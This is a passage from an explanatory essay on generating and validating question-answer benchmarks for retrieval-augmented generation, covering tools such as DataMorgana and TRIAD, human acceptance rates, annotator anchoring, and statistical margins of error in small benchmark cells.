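| Phrasing | Short natural 0.4, long natural 0.2, short search query 0.3, long search query 0.1 | Long natural |
| Wording | Similar to the document 0.5, distant from it 0.5 | Distant |
| User | Customer 0.8, financial adviser 0.2 | Customer |

The chance of this combination is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.0144, so a test of 1,000 items would have about 14 like it. DataMorgana also picks a document at random, in this case the passage on selling fees. It puts the document and the five descriptions into a prompt and asks the authoring model for several question-and-answer pairs, three in the published experiments. The prompt warns that users can't see the document. The model might write these questions:

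1. "I put money into the Harbour Bond Fund ten days ago. What will I be charged if I take it out today?"
2. "What is the fee for selling the Harbour Bond Fund after ten days?"
3. "I joined the fund in this prospectus ten days ago. What would it cost me to leave?"

A filter then checks that each question-answer pair follows the prompt, fits the categories and has an answer faithful to the document. Only the first question passes, with the answer 0.5%. The second fails because it has no premise and reuses the document's terms, and the third fails because it refers to a document that the user can't see. If several had passed, DataMorgana would have picked one at random.

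Because the tool draws each category separately, it can match the overall shares of search queries and advisers, but it can't make advisers more likely than other users to type search queries unless the designer merges the two categorisations. Some combinations also make little sense. For example, a search query of fewer than seven words has hardly any room for a premise. The early release did nothing to prevent such combinations.

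A more serious limitation for a finance test is that the probabilities apply to questions and users, while the documents come from the corpus at random, so the mix of topics depends on the corpus. Over half the passages in OmniEval's collection are short database records, so most questions would be about those records, even if customers rarely asked about them. Filice and colleagues planned to add control over document sampling.

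### Variety and quality in DataMorgana's questions

Filice and colleagues mainly tested how varied the questions were. They compared DataMorgana with a single fixed prompt and with two other generators, Know Your RAG and DeepEval, all using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One corpus was 147 scientific articles on coronaviruses, for which biomedical experts had already written 2,019 questions. Each method wrote as many questions on each article as the experts had. Lower figures in this table mean more variety.

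| Measure | Fixed prompt | Know Your RAG | DeepEval | DataMorgana | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that share a four-word phrase with another question | 92.0% | 61.3% | 64.4% | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Questions with one of the three commonest grammatical openings | 15.9% | 6.9% | 12.6% | 5.8% | 16.7% |
| Average similarity in meaning between two questions | 0.301 | 0.265 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.182 |

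The improvement over a fixed prompt is large, and nearly all of it comes from the question categories. Without them, 90.8% of DataMorgana's questions shared a phrase with another question, compared with 40.1% when only the user categories were removed. This is partly because there were four question categorisations and just one for users.

Variety in generated questions is useful only if it resembles the variety of real questions, and the evidence for that is weaker. The experts opened their questions in fewer ways than DataMorgana did, but their questions differed more in meaning. Filice and colleagues discount the difference in openings because the experts were volunteers writing for a dataset. That objection doesn't apply to their second corpus, which pairs Wikipedia passages with questions from real users. There, 35.7% of the real questions shared a phrase with another, against 14.0%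 of DataMorgana's, and the real questions again differed more in meaning (0.016 against 0.052, where lower means more varied). DataMorgana's questions seem to vary more in wording than users' questions do, but less in content.

Filice and colleagues point out that the measures also give higher scores to technical vocabulary. They found that questions from simulated experts scored as more diverse than those from simulated non-experts on every measure. A designer who chose a generator by these scores alone would end up with too many expert questions.

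The evidence on quality is thin. The researchers checked about 200 questions by hand for text quality and relevance to the source document, and reported "close to perfect results" without giving a figure. They put off a proper study of whether the answers are correct.

The later conference version, *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), adds a larger check with 200 questions for each method and corpus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged questions it had written itself, yet it rated only 89% of DataMorgana's questions on the coronavirus articles as answerable from the source document, compared with 98% for the fixed prompt. On documents from a government chatbot for citizens, the figures were 82% and 96%. Asking for a particular kind of question from a random document apparently makes it less likely that the document can answer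 it. The conference paper again leaves evaluation of the reference answers for future work, so neither paper measures how often DataMorgana's answer key is right.

### The LiveRAG challenge

The LiveRAG challenge, an international competition that ran from March to May 2025, used questions generated with DataMorgana (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, *SIGIR 2025*). All teams searched the same 15 million web documents and used the same answering model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, so they competed mostly on retrieval and prompting.

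The organisers categorised questions in seven ways, including by type of answer and amount of misspelling. They also assigned each question one of four user types: novice, expert, researcher or journalist. Some categories, such as comparisons, required at least two documents. On 12 May, each team took part in one of two sessions and had two hours to answer 500 unseen questions. The sessions shared 105 questions, which let the organisers compare scores between them.

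Twenty-five teams submitted valid answers on time. A judge model scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 2, and people then reviewed the leading entries. The session winners scored 1.20 and 1.23. Falcon3 with no retrieval scored 0.34 and 0.31, and every team beat it, though the weakest only narrowly.

Teams could not easily tune their systems to the test itself because the questions were new and the deadline was short. But they had been using DataMorgana for weeks to train and evaluate those systems, so they could tune to the kind of question it writes. A system that ranks high is good at DataMorgana's questions, but some of that skill may not carry over to questions from other sources. The organisers also chose their categories to produce varied and difficult cases, so the scores don't predict how well a system would work for any particular group of users.

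### A full grid or a weighted sample

Filling every cell equally and sampling by expected traffic can lead to opposite conclusions about the same systems. Suppose 80% of a bank's customers ask about fees and 20% want to compare products. System A answers 90% of fee questions and 40% of comparisons correctly, while system B answers 80% and 70%. System B scores higher with equal cells (75% to 65%), but system A scores higher with traffic sampling (80% to 78%).

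| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each kind | 65% | 75% |
| In proportion to traffic | 80% | 78% |

The bank can use the weighted test to find out how many customers will get a correct answer. The equal test is more useful to an engineer, who needs enough comparison questions to see where each system fails.

Equal cells are also better for studying what makes questions hard. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) reports an experiment that used DataMorgana to generate 1,000 questions, about 250 for each combination of simple or complex question and wording similar to or distant from the source document. The researchers drew novice and expert users at random in equal shares, so that differences in performance would come from the questions. This design can show whether distant wording lowers performance more on complex questions than on simple ones.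 A sample weighted by traffic might have too few complex questions with distant wording to show that.

A designer who knows the traffic can also calculate the weighted score from a full grid by multiplying each cell's score by its share of traffic and adding the results. For system A, that is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. The full grid's scores can't be recovered from a weighted sample that leaves some cells empty. A full grid is therefore better when there are few cells and the budget can fill them, but it is rarely practical with 960 cells.

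The probabilities that a company gives DataMorgana before launch are guesses, but they are explicit, and the company can correct them later. The cells in OmniEval's synthetic set are uneven, but they aren't weighted by traffic.

### Writing items and filtering them

Most pipelines that write test items follow a pattern that Filice and colleagues call "generate then filter". OmniEval's GPT-4 writer and GPT-4 filter are one version. A thorough version has five steps:

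1. Sample documents from the corpus.
2. Have a language model write questions and answers from each document.
3. Check that each answer follows from its document.
4. Enter each question into a retriever and check that it finds the source document.
5. Remove questions that nearly repeat others.

ARES, a 2024 evaluation tool, is an early example in RAG testing. According to Filice and colleagues, it keeps an item only if a search using the question ranks the source document first. RAGAS, another widely used tool, is best known for its automatic scores but also generates tests. It first builds a knowledge graph of the corpus. For single-hop questions, according to its documentation, it lists all combinations of a node, a type of user, a style and a length, then samples as many as it needs.

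Each check misses some faults. In step 3, a model that checks its own items may repeat its mistakes, as in OmniEval. The checker also has only the source document, so it can pass an answer that is wrong because the document is out of date.

Step 4 helps remove vague questions. "What is the selling fee?" would match hundreds of fund documents, and the retriever probably wouldn't return the right one. But the check also removes clear questions that the retriever handles badly, such as those that use a customer's words instead of the document's. The remaining questions are easier for that retriever and others like it. A designer who wants to compare retrievers should at least run the check with one that isn't in the comparison, or keep any item whose source appears in, say, the top hundred results.

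Step 5 requires a rule for what counts as a repeat. *FAB-Bench* (Qian, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for semiconductor manufacturing, gives its rule in full. A program measures how much a new question overlaps with earlier ones, on a scale up to 1, and rejects it if the overlap exceeds a threshold of 0.70 to 0.80, depending on how technical the document is. The threshold falls by 0.05 with each retry, to a minimum of 0.50. The paper describes this as relaxing the rule, although a lower threshold would normally reject more questions. The researchers kept 200 of over 1,300 candidates.

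Another way to avoid repeats is to write more questions than needed and choose among them. Microsoft's *AutoQ* (2025) documents the question generator in BenchmarkQED. In its example settings, the generator writes twice as many candidates as it needs, then groups similar ones and picks the best-ranked. For multi-hop questions, it writes ten times as many because so many fail the quality checks.

### Checking that a question needs two passages

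OmniEval mostly avoids this difficulty by giving GPT-4 one passage and counting a question that requires a calculation as multi-hop. FAB-Bench joins two related passages from different documents before the model writes anything. The model can still write a question about only one of them, so joining them doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on both, although Qian and colleagues claim it does.

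*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) describes a program that generates multi-hop questions. TRIAD starts with one passage and retrieves similar ones from the RAG system's own database. A language model then looks for a topic that connects them. If there is none, the program tries topics from the individual passages and looks for other passages that contain the same words. Once the program has a topic and enough passages, the model writes a question of a set type. For instance, a composition question might ask for the capital of the country where someone was born, so a system has to find the country before it can look for the capital.

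A second model then checks whether the question is clear, whether the answer is correct and whether the question needs all the passages. It also checks each passage alone and rejects the question if any single passage is enough to answer it. A rejected question goes back to the writer with an explanation, and the program discards it if it fails a second time.

Brehme and Jatowt set out to write 600 questions for each of two collections of Wikipedia text. For the first collection, 703 drafts, counting rewrites, yielded 481 accepted questions. The general quality check rejected 135 drafts and the single-passage test rejected 97. For the second, 723 drafts yielded 478 accepted questions, and the same two checks rejected 186 and 74. A pipeline without the single-passage test would presumably have kept many of the 171 drafts that test rejected and labelled them multi-hop.

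People who inspected a sample still found accepted questions that one passage could answer. A printed example of the feedback shows how this can happen. The first draft asked which of two breeds, the Romanian Raven Shepherd Dog or the Tsigai sheep, came from Asia Minor according to "the provided text". The checker rightly flagged that phrase, but suggested asking "Where did the Tsigai sheep breed originate?", which needs only one passage. The revised question asks which of the two is the leading breed in Moldova. A passage on the Tsigai alone would probably answer that too.

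After validation, TRIAD retrieves more passages similar to the marked ones and has a model label each as relevant or not, so fewer relevant passages go unmarked. An answering model that receives only the irrelevant passages should reply that it can't answer. In the experiment, two of the three models did so more than 99% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so about 94% of the time. This tests how a model reacts when retrieval fails, but not whether a system recognises a question that the whole corpus can't answer.

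The passages for TRIAD's questions are also easy to retrieve, because similarity search chose them. A standard retriever found 91% of the marked passages for questions from the first collection, but only 19% for HotpotQA, the human-written set that the collection came from. That retriever used the same embedding model as TRIAD. Google's embedding models, which were not used to write the questions, did slightly better, so the advantage seems to extend to other kinds of similarity search. Brehme and Jatowt acknowledge this bias but argue that the questions are still suitable for comparing systems.

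### Questions from a knowledge graph

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the question's structure to the language model. It starts from Wikipedia sentences with citations, takes the fact from the sentence, and uses the cited web pages as the source documents. A person has already chosen these pages as evidence, so the link between fact and source doesn't depend on a search program.

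The pipeline first splits a sentence into separate claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. A language model checks that at least one cited page supports the claim, since many pages have gone offline or contain the evidence only in a video. The model then turns the fact into a small knowledge graph. Fixed rules, with no further choices by the model, produce up to three versions of the graph:

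- For a single-hop question, the program hides one name, which becomes the answer.
- For a multi-hop question, it joins two graphs. If the hidden name in one graph appears in the other, a system must work out that name before it can reach the final answer.
- For a false-premise question, it changes a detail such as a surname or a date. One example asks which geological formation "located in Peru" contains a certain fossil, and the correct response is that the premise is false.

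The program also disguises some details in the first two kinds of question, so that a system can't find the page by matching exact words. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo" becomes "C. Ronaldo", and a date becomes "9 months ago". The language model writes the question only after this step, adding one fact from the graph at a time. A final check removes questions with more than one possible answer, and another pass tidies the wording.

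The pipeline produced 1,838 questions from 2,000 recent Wikipedia articles in 16 hours, for about $18. Do and colleagues used 1,000 of them as their benchmark. Each question has labels for its topic, the language of the evidence, the date, the number of hops and whether it has a false premise, so users can select questions by any combination of labels. The labels don't form a grid with planned cell sizes, and some combinations are scarce. Only 62 of the 1,000 questions are multi-hop, because the pipeline can write one only when two facts share a suitable name.

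Questions with a controlled structure can still sound unnatural. One published multi-hop example uses more than seventy words to ask for the name of a gas supplier, including details of a Moldovan energy crisis, the weather and the buildings that lost their supply. The extra detail helps make the answer unique, but few people would type such a question into a search box. The method also depends on text with citations that support particular facts. Do and colleagues say that adapting it even to scientific papers and legal cases would require a substantial redesign, and a bank's fee schedules usually have no such citations.

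## Human inspection of generated items and what an acceptance rate shows

Most of the pipelines above use a model to check model-written items, so their builders usually have people read some of the finished items too. They then prominently report the acceptance rate, the share of items those readers approve, as OmniEval does with the 87.47% in its abstract. The value of this figure depends on what the readers had to decide and which items they were given.

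### What counts as acceptance

OmniEval's acceptance rate includes items with an error that needed fixing. If Wang and colleagues had counted only items that needed no change, the rate would have been at most 57%.

Do and colleagues applied a stricter rule to IRB, their set of questions built from Wikipedia citations. Student volunteers read 200 randomly chosen items, two people to an item, and discussed any disagreement. They first checked that the question was well formed, ruling out bad grammar and questions that give away their own answer. They then ticked the facts that helped to answer it, and judged whether those facts justified the stored answer and whether any other answer would also be correct. Of the 200 items, 189 (94.5%) passed every step. Ten questions were malformed and one answer was invalid.

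No item failed the middle step, but that step was easier to pass than Do and colleagues imply. They define "fact necessity" as needing information from every part of the underlying fact, but they told annotators to tick a fact if it held "any information" useful for the answer. A fact can be useful without being necessary, so the lack of failures doesn't prove that a system must find all the evidence.

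For TRIAD, the multi-hop generator, Brehme and Jatowt checked 100 accepted questions from each of their two collections for four properties. About 90% of the questions were answerable from their passages, and 92% were unambiguous. The reference answer was correct for 92% of the questions in the first collection and 98% in the second, and 91% and 85% of the questions, respectively, needed more than one passage.

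They don't report how many items passed on all four counts, but the separate rates limit the possible range. If the failures overlap as much as possible, as many as 90% of the items in the first collection and 85% in the second could be sound. If every failure fell on a different item, only 65% of each collection would be sound, even though the four separate rates are each around 90%.

Brehme and Jatowt also examined 40 drafts rejected by TRIAD's validator, the model that checks the questions. They judged the reasons correct for 85% of the rejections in the first collection and 90% in the second. They call the remaining 15% and 10% a "false rejection rate", but that term normally means the share of good questions that are rejected. That share is probably below 10%, because the validator accepted about twice as many drafts as it rejected. Rejecting a good question mostly wastes money, which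 is less serious than letting a bad question into the test.

The lowest rates come from AutoQA, a set of questions about car workshop manuals. Rakshit, Zhou and colleagues built it for *Less Is More* (2026) to test a retrieval method that uses both text and images. Each question refers to a photograph from the web and is supposed to require two manuals. One annotator read 50 of the 885 final items and found 80% answerable and 86% of the reference answers complete. Only 52% of the questions matched their photograph properly, and 46% needed both manuals.

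| Set | When people looked | What counted as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniEval | After the model filter, before human correction | Good, or fixable by a person | 87.47% of 910 |
| IRB | After all automatic checks | Clear question, useful facts, and a justified and unique answer | 94.5% of 200 |
| TRIAD | After the validator | Four properties, scored separately | 85% to 98% on each, 100 items per collection |
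| AutoQA | After the model filter | Four properties, scored separately | 46% to 86% on each, 50 items |

Nobody can rank the four sets by these figures. IRB's rate is higher than OmniEval's, for example, but the annotators followed different rules and judged different kinds of question. AutoQA has no overall rate, though it can't be above 46%, because an item that fails on one property fails overall.

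### Why a filter cannot check its own work

Human inspection found that only 46% of AutoQA's final items needed both manuals, which is surprising because a filter had already tested for this. GPT-4o wrote 1,449 candidate questions, scored them, and judged that 71.8% depended on both manuals. The filter removed the rest, so all 885 final items had GPT-4o's approval on this point. The human figure should therefore be compared with 100%, because the 71.8% is a share of the candidates and not of the final items.

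Part of the gap arises because the annotator passed a question only if it required both manuals, whereas GPT-4o could pass one that merely combined information from both. The stricter standard is the right one for testing whether a system can find a second document. One of the printed questions asks how to use a particular tool to remove a camshaft adjuster, which sounds like something a single manual would explain.

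A filter's pass rate can't reveal this kind of failure. Imagine two builders who each start with 1,000 candidates:

- The first builder has 720 questions that need both documents, and a perfect filter that passes exactly those.
- The second has only 400 such questions. The filter passes 360 of them, along with 360 of the 600 that need just one document.

Both builders report a 72% pass rate, but half of the second builder's final set is mislabelled. Running the filter again wouldn't reveal the difference, because it would approve nearly all the items that had already passed in both sets. The builders need a judgement that doesn't come from the filter. Rakshit and colleagues make the same point about their own data, and describe AutoQA as a model-curated testbed rather than a human-validated standard.

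TRIAD's validator is a different model from the one that writes the questions, though both are from Google's Gemini family. It did better than AutoQA's filter but still missed many faulty questions. In the second collection, it rejected 74 drafts as answerable from a single passage. If 15% of the 478 accepted questions also have this fault, as the human check suggests, it missed about 72 more.

### From the sample to the items nobody read

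The point of reading a sample is to learn about the rest of the set. The AutoQA annotator found 40 of 50 items answerable, but another fifty would probably have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a pass rate *p* in a sample of *n* items, a common version called the Wilson interval has these two ends:

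(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 40 out of 50, this comes to (0.838 ± 0.117)/1.077, or about 67% to 89%. The same formula gives the other intervals below.

| Check | Passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniEval: good or fixable | 796 of 910 | 87.5% | 85% to 89% |
| IRB: passed every step | 189 of 200 | 94.5% | 90% to 97% |
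| TRIAD, second collection: needs several passages | 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| TRIAD: rejection was right | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 74% to 95% |
| AutoQA: answerable | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| AutoQA: needs both manuals | 23 of 50 | 46% | 33% to 60% |

Both samples give a rate of 87.5%, but the confidence interval from the 40 rejections is nearly five times as wide as the one from the 910 items. Even if a sample of *n* items has no faults, the true fault rate could be as high as 3/*n*, by a rule of thumb called the rule of three. For a sample of fifty, that is 6%.

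For IRB, the interval implies that about 30 to 100 of the 1,000 questions have a fault that annotators would recognise. In OmniEval, the calculation matters most for the synthetic test set, which has about 7,900 items that nobody corrected. At the rates in the inspected sample, roughly 990 of these would be unusable and another 2,400 would contain an error that a person could fix.

These are rough estimates, partly because the annotators' sample covered every cell of the grid, while 38% of the synthetic test items are conversational. If conversational items failed 20% of the time and all others 10%, a sample with equal numbers from each of the five task classes would have a 12% failure rate, but the rate for the whole synthetic set would be about 14%.

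The 87.47% doesn't describe either set Wang and colleagues released. The repaired human set should be better if the repairs were right, while the share of items without errors in the uncorrected synthetic set is probably closer to 57%. Someone, preferably not the people who made the corrections, would have to inspect a fresh sample of the corrected items to get a figure for the human set.

A confidence interval also doesn't account for annotators' mistakes. If OmniEval's annotators noticed only 70% of the unusable items, the true share of unusable items would be nearly 18%, not the 12.5% they found. The acceptance rate would then be about 82%, below the bottom of the interval.

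### Finding and repairing faults

One person read 50 AutoQA items and found that only 23 of the questions did what the benchmark was designed for, so the true share is probably below half. If the true share were 71.8%, a count of 23 or lower would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Fifty items are too few to distinguish a rate of 85% from one of 90%, but they are enough to find a fault this large.

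Inspection can also show where a pipeline goes wrong. Do and colleagues traced most of the malformed IRB questions to the step that turns sentences into a knowledge graph, which sometimes gave a name the wrong type or lost part of the information. Improving that step also improves the questions that nobody inspected.

The most thorough approach is to read every item and fix any errors. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test set that a program extracted from AI papers. Sixteen students, chosen from 30 candidates, practised on 50 examples and then compared the test examples with the original papers. They rewrote those with errors and removed any with made-up results or unfair comparisons. Checking every item removes the need to estimate the quality of unread ones, though the checkers can still make mistakes. This is practical for a few hundred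 items but much less so for OmniEval's 7,900.

### Whether seeing an answer sways the checker

IRB's annotators saw the stored answer and decided whether the facts justified it. This is quicker than working out the answer independently, but seeing an answer first may bias annotators towards agreeing with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check such suggestions. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value for one type of emissions in one year, presented as an AI's answer, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values by hand, basing the wrong ones on typical mistakes of language models. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

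Participants were right 66% to 68% of the time. That is a modest result, since somebody who rejected every value would have scored 57%. How often they caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the suggested value | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number for a different year or type of emission | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the definitions shown on the screen | 31% |

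Each type of error had only a few tables, so the 31% may partly reflect one hard table. Still, the pattern is a concern for finance benchmarks, where the worst mistakes often come from applying the wrong rule. A checker will probably notice if an answer says 5% instead of 0.5%, but may well miss that the fee applies to a different class of investor.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer values, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no worse. OmniEval's annotators likewise had to repair any item they marked as fixable, which may have encouraged them to accept some without repair. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

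Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show how they would have done without one. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and a control group saw none. Those with suggestions worked no faster, but mostly felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

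A conversation about vaccines may have several defensible labels, so a suggestion can easily sway the choice of label. There is less room for a suggestion to sway a judgement about a fund's selling fee. The result therefore applies most directly to the more subjective judgements in an inspection, such as whether a question fits its topic or whether a long answer is complete.

RAG evaluation provides similar evidence, though it is harder to interpret. In the competition described by Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, professional assessors judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence. On 22 topics the assessors worked alone, and their verdict matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. On another 14 topics they saw GPT-4o's verdict first, and the match rose to 72%. Some of the increase may come from the difference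 in topics rather than from seeing the verdict.

More agreement with the model doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, either. Another person re-judged 537 of the cases where the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor only about a third of the time. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew. Seeing a model's verdict might help with such lapses. But the re-check covered only disagreements, so it doesn't measure how often assessors accepted a wrong verdict from the model.

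A simple precaution is to show checkers the model's suggestion only after they have made their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling texts in several languages, did this with its annotators. The model was still useful because it sometimes found labels that people had overlooked. For a RAG item, a checker could read the Harbour prospectus and write down the fee for selling after ten days before seeing the stored answer. A checker who had written 0.5% would easily notice a stored answer of 1.5%.

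Model labels can also save assessors work without being shown to them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a set-up in which a model discarded passages it labelled irrelevant and assessors judged the rest without seeing its labels. This keeps the labels from influencing the assessors' judgements, but nobody checks the discarded passages for relevant ones.

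### Faults that a careful reader cannot see

A person who reads only the source passage can't tell when another document contradicts it, and neither can a model that checks items against their source document. If a later notice in the same corpus raises the Harbour fee from 0.5% to 0.75%, the item still passes inspection, and a system that answers from the newer notice loses the point. IRB's annotators judged answers against short extracted facts, so they couldn't discover a conflict elsewhere in the collection.

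IRB's results suggest that the collection contained more evidence than was marked. Do and colleagues called a case "hopeless" if the model had failed to answer from memory and the retriever had failed to find the marked documents. Excluding false-premise questions, the eight models they tested still answered 40% to 54% of these cases correctly. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents contained the answer or helped the model work it out. A simpler explanation for some cases may be that one of several marked documents was enough, since retrieval counted as correct only if it found all of them. The 94.5% acceptance rate did not show that models could often answer without the full set of marked documents.

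Inspectors also can't tell from reading an item whether a model already knows the answer. When given no documents, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of IRB's ordinary single-hop questions correctly, and Meta's Llama-4-Scout answered 8%. One model can therefore answer from memory a question that another model needs retrieval to answer.

None of the four inspections assessed whether anyone would want to know the answers. The finished TRIAD set includes the question "Did Hijokaidan's early lineup have more members than the Doberman ensemble?" It is hard to imagine a user typing this, though it may be clear, correct and impossible to answer from a single passage. Designers could ask annotators to rate how likely users are to ask each question, and staff who deal with customers might do this well. Other annotators would have to guess what users want, and the model-written questions already depend on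 much the same kind of guess.

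## What the score in a single cell can show

Even if every item in a cell were free of errors, the cell's score would still depend partly on which questions the authoring model happened to write. With only twenty questions, a few easy ones can make a weak system look good. Anyone who uses a grid to find weak cells needs to know how much each score could vary by chance.

### Margins of error in small cells

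For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items, the simplest 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The best systems scored about 44% on OmniEval. The table gives margins for that score, using the cell counts Wang and colleagues published.

| OmniEval cell | Items | Margin at 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Average synthetic cell, training items included | 142 | 8 points |
| Average synthetic cell, test items only | 99 | 10 points |
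| Average human-set cell | 22 | 21 points |
| Largest synthetic cell (conversational, stocks) | 464 | 5 points |
| Smallest synthetic cell (long-form, regulatory reports) | 20 | 22 points |
| Smallest human-set cell (multi-hop, artificial intelligence) | 14 | 26 points |

A score of 44% in an average human-set cell is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 23% to 65%. These margins are upper limits because OmniEval gives partial credit, and partial-credit scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones. But the formula assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful here.

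The simple formula becomes unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. If a system gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval from the previous section gives a more sensible 84% to 100%, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either that or a simple Bayesian interval. They also argue that a benchmark's total size doesn't justify using the formula when the benchmark consists of small, different sub-tasks.

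Comparing two systems in one cell is even harder, because both scores are uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing them question by question. If both systems tend to fail on the same questions, the difficulty of those questions largely cancels out. For two systems near 44% on 22 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 29 points if the analyst ignores the pairing, and about 21 if the analyst uses it and the systems' results have a correlation of 0.5.

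Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. In one example with fairly favourable assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions. A grid of eighty cells would need about 78,000 items to do this in every cell. In a second example, answers also vary from one run to the next. Under those assumptions, the smallest difference a cell can reliably detect is about 40 points with 22 items and about 19 points with 99. Asking every question ten times and averaging the results lowers these figures to about 23 and 11. More repeats would help little, because they don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

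### Eighty chances of a false alarm

Suppose a system is equally good at everything, and an analyst checks whether each cell differs from the overall average. At the usual 5% significance level, about four of the eighty cells will appear unusually strong or weak by chance. If the cells are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 98%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For eighty cells, the 1.96 in the formula becomes about 3.42, and the margin in an average human-set cell grows from 21 to 36 points. To stand out from an average of 44%, a cell would need a score below about 8% or above 80%. *evalci*, a Python library from 2026, applies corrections for multiple comparisons to tables of many models, and they are equally necessary for a table of many cells.

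The problem also affects cells that someone singles out after seeing the results. Wang and colleagues highlight two of DeepSeek-V2's most extreme scores, a high one on extractive questions about funds and a low one on conversational questions about artificial intelligence. Extreme scores are usually partly due to luck, so both would probably be less extreme on new questions. An analyst who suspects a particular weakness can avoid this problem by naming the cell in advance, or by writing new items for it after the first test.

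### Hard tasks, hard topics and weak cells

A cell can also have a low score without anything being special about that combination. In this invented example, a system does 20 points worse on conversational questions than on extractive ones, and 20 points worse on artificial intelligence than on funds:

| | Funds | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 80% | 60% |
| Conversational | 60% | 40% |

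Although 40% is the lowest score, the two separate difficulties, which statisticians call main effects, fully account for it. If the last cell were 20% instead, the system would have an extra weakness in conversations about artificial intelligence, which is called an interaction. With main effects only, the sensible fixes are to handle conversations better in general and to provide better documents on artificial intelligence. Only an interaction would justify studying that cell by itself.

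The same calculation works for DeepSeek's two highlighted cells. Each cell's expected score is the task average plus the topic average, minus the overall average.

| Cell | Task average | Topic average | Overall | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, artificial intelligence | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Extractive, funds | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

A hard task combined with a hard topic explains almost all of the weak cell's low score. In the strong cell, DeepSeek beats its expected score by 0.15, which could reflect a real interaction between task and topic. Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also beat their expected scores there, by 0.06 and 0.07, so the cause is probably the questions rather than a strength specific to DeepSeek. All three models answered the same 20 questions, which may just have been easy.

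Interactions are harder to measure than single scores. An interaction in a two-by-two table is a difference between two differences, so it combines the uncertainty of all four cells. If the cells are the same size, its margin of error is twice that of one cell, or about 41 points for average cells in the human set and 20 points for average cells in the synthetic set.

In GRADE, Lee and colleagues find that errors generally rise towards the hardest corner of the grid, but some cells break this pattern. They attribute these exceptions to "complex interactions between retrieval and reasoning". However, each cell has only about 50 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, and the published grids have no error bars. Chance could account for many of the exceptions.

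### Items that share a passage

OmniEval's pipeline can write several items from one passage. If the retriever can't find that passage, the system is likely to fail on all of them, so ten such items provide less information than ten items from ten passages. Under a standard formula from survey research, if each passage supplies *V* items and results within a passage have a correlation of *ρ*, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*).

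For example, suppose a cell has 99 conversational items, three from each of 33 passages, and scores on items from the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. The margin of error grows by a factor of √1.6, or 1.26, from about 10 points to about 12, which is the margin for 62 independent items.

The effect of shared sources can be far larger. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Variants of one template are almost copies, so their correlation was about 0.74, compared with typically only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software repository. RAG items from one passage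 probably fall between the two, but OmniEval publishes counts of items but not of passages, so readers can't correct for this correlation.

OmniEval tries every task on each passage, so one passage that is hard to retrieve can lower the scores in five cells of the same topic. Five low scores may therefore come from a few difficult passages, which makes them weaker evidence of a difficult topic than they appear.

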